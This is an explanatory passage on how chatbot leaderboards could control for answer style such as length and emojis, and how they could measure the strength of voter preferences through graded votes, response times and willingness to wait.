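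*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) addressed the same problem in a benchmark with an AI judge. It fitted a model of the judge's preferences and used it to predict what they would be if both answers had the same length. This correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although those votes may also favour longer answers.

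Operators have since added controls for other features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes controls for the number of emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Reasonable people could disagree about which features count as style. Loading time, for example, has no bearing on whether an answer is correct, but it may matter a lot to someone who uses a chatbot all day.

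Style control alone would not solve the typo example. B always has one more typo than A, so the regression cannot use their battles to separate the typo's effect from a general difference between the models. It would have to estimate that effect from battles between other models whose typo counts vary, where a typo matters far less.

### Measuring the size of a preference

A leaderboard could ask voters whether an answer is "slightly better" or "much better". Fang and colleagues review extensions of Bradley–Terry that can use such results. Graded votes could give even an undefeated model a finite rating, because an extremely large gap would imply that nearly every voter chooses "much better".

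Suppose votes on other models show that people choose "much better" when they perceive a lead of more than 400 points. If every voter calls A slightly better than B, the best-fitting gap is half that threshold, or 200 points, whether there are 100 votes or 10,000. But at 200 points, the Elo formula predicts that B wins 24% of battles. Since B never wins, the grades would show that votes on this pair are much less noisy than votes on other pairs.

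Voters' grades can be inaccurate and may not be comparable between voters. When Cattell and Fullerton asked someone to move an arm half of 500 millimetres, the average result was 305, and an attempt to double 300 gave 560. In their experiments with lights, a person's confidence matched their own accuracy fairly well, but differences in confidence between people did not indicate who was more accurate. An operator should therefore compare each voter's grades only with that voter's other grades.

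The wording of the question also matters. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) discuss evidence that when a scale has no natural zero, people judge differences even if asked for ratios. A leaderboard's zero is arbitrary, so it makes more sense to ask "How much better is this answer?" than "How many times better is it?"

Response times could provide further evidence of how strongly voters prefer one answer, without an extra question. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and *Time will tell* shows how such data can support predictions about pairs that have never been compared. A voter might need a minute to find one typo but only a few seconds to see that an answer is useless. The analysis would have to account for reading time, since longer answers also slow voters down.

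The most direct measure would be what users are willing to give up for the answer they prefer. Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* recounts an old dispute about whether choices can show how strong a preference is. The economist Lionel Robbins believed that people can judge differences in preference, such as preferring a Rembrandt to a Holbein by far less than a Holbein to a Munnings. Oskar Lange had argued that choices reveal only rankings. An ordinary vote has this limitation, but an operator can make users choose between waiting for the answer they prefer and getting the other one immediately.

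If users would wait one second to avoid a typo, the corrected model is worth one second per prompt to them. If they would wait five minutes for each much better answer, and the other model gives one on a tenth of prompts, that model is worth an average of 30 seconds per prompt. By this measure, the model with the 35-point lead is 30 times as large an improvement as the undefeated one.

Making people actually wait would be more convincing than asking how long they would wait, although some users value their time more than others. Most votes need only a ranking, so an operator could run these tests on a small random sample of battles, with enough involving the dominant model to estimate how much users value its wins.
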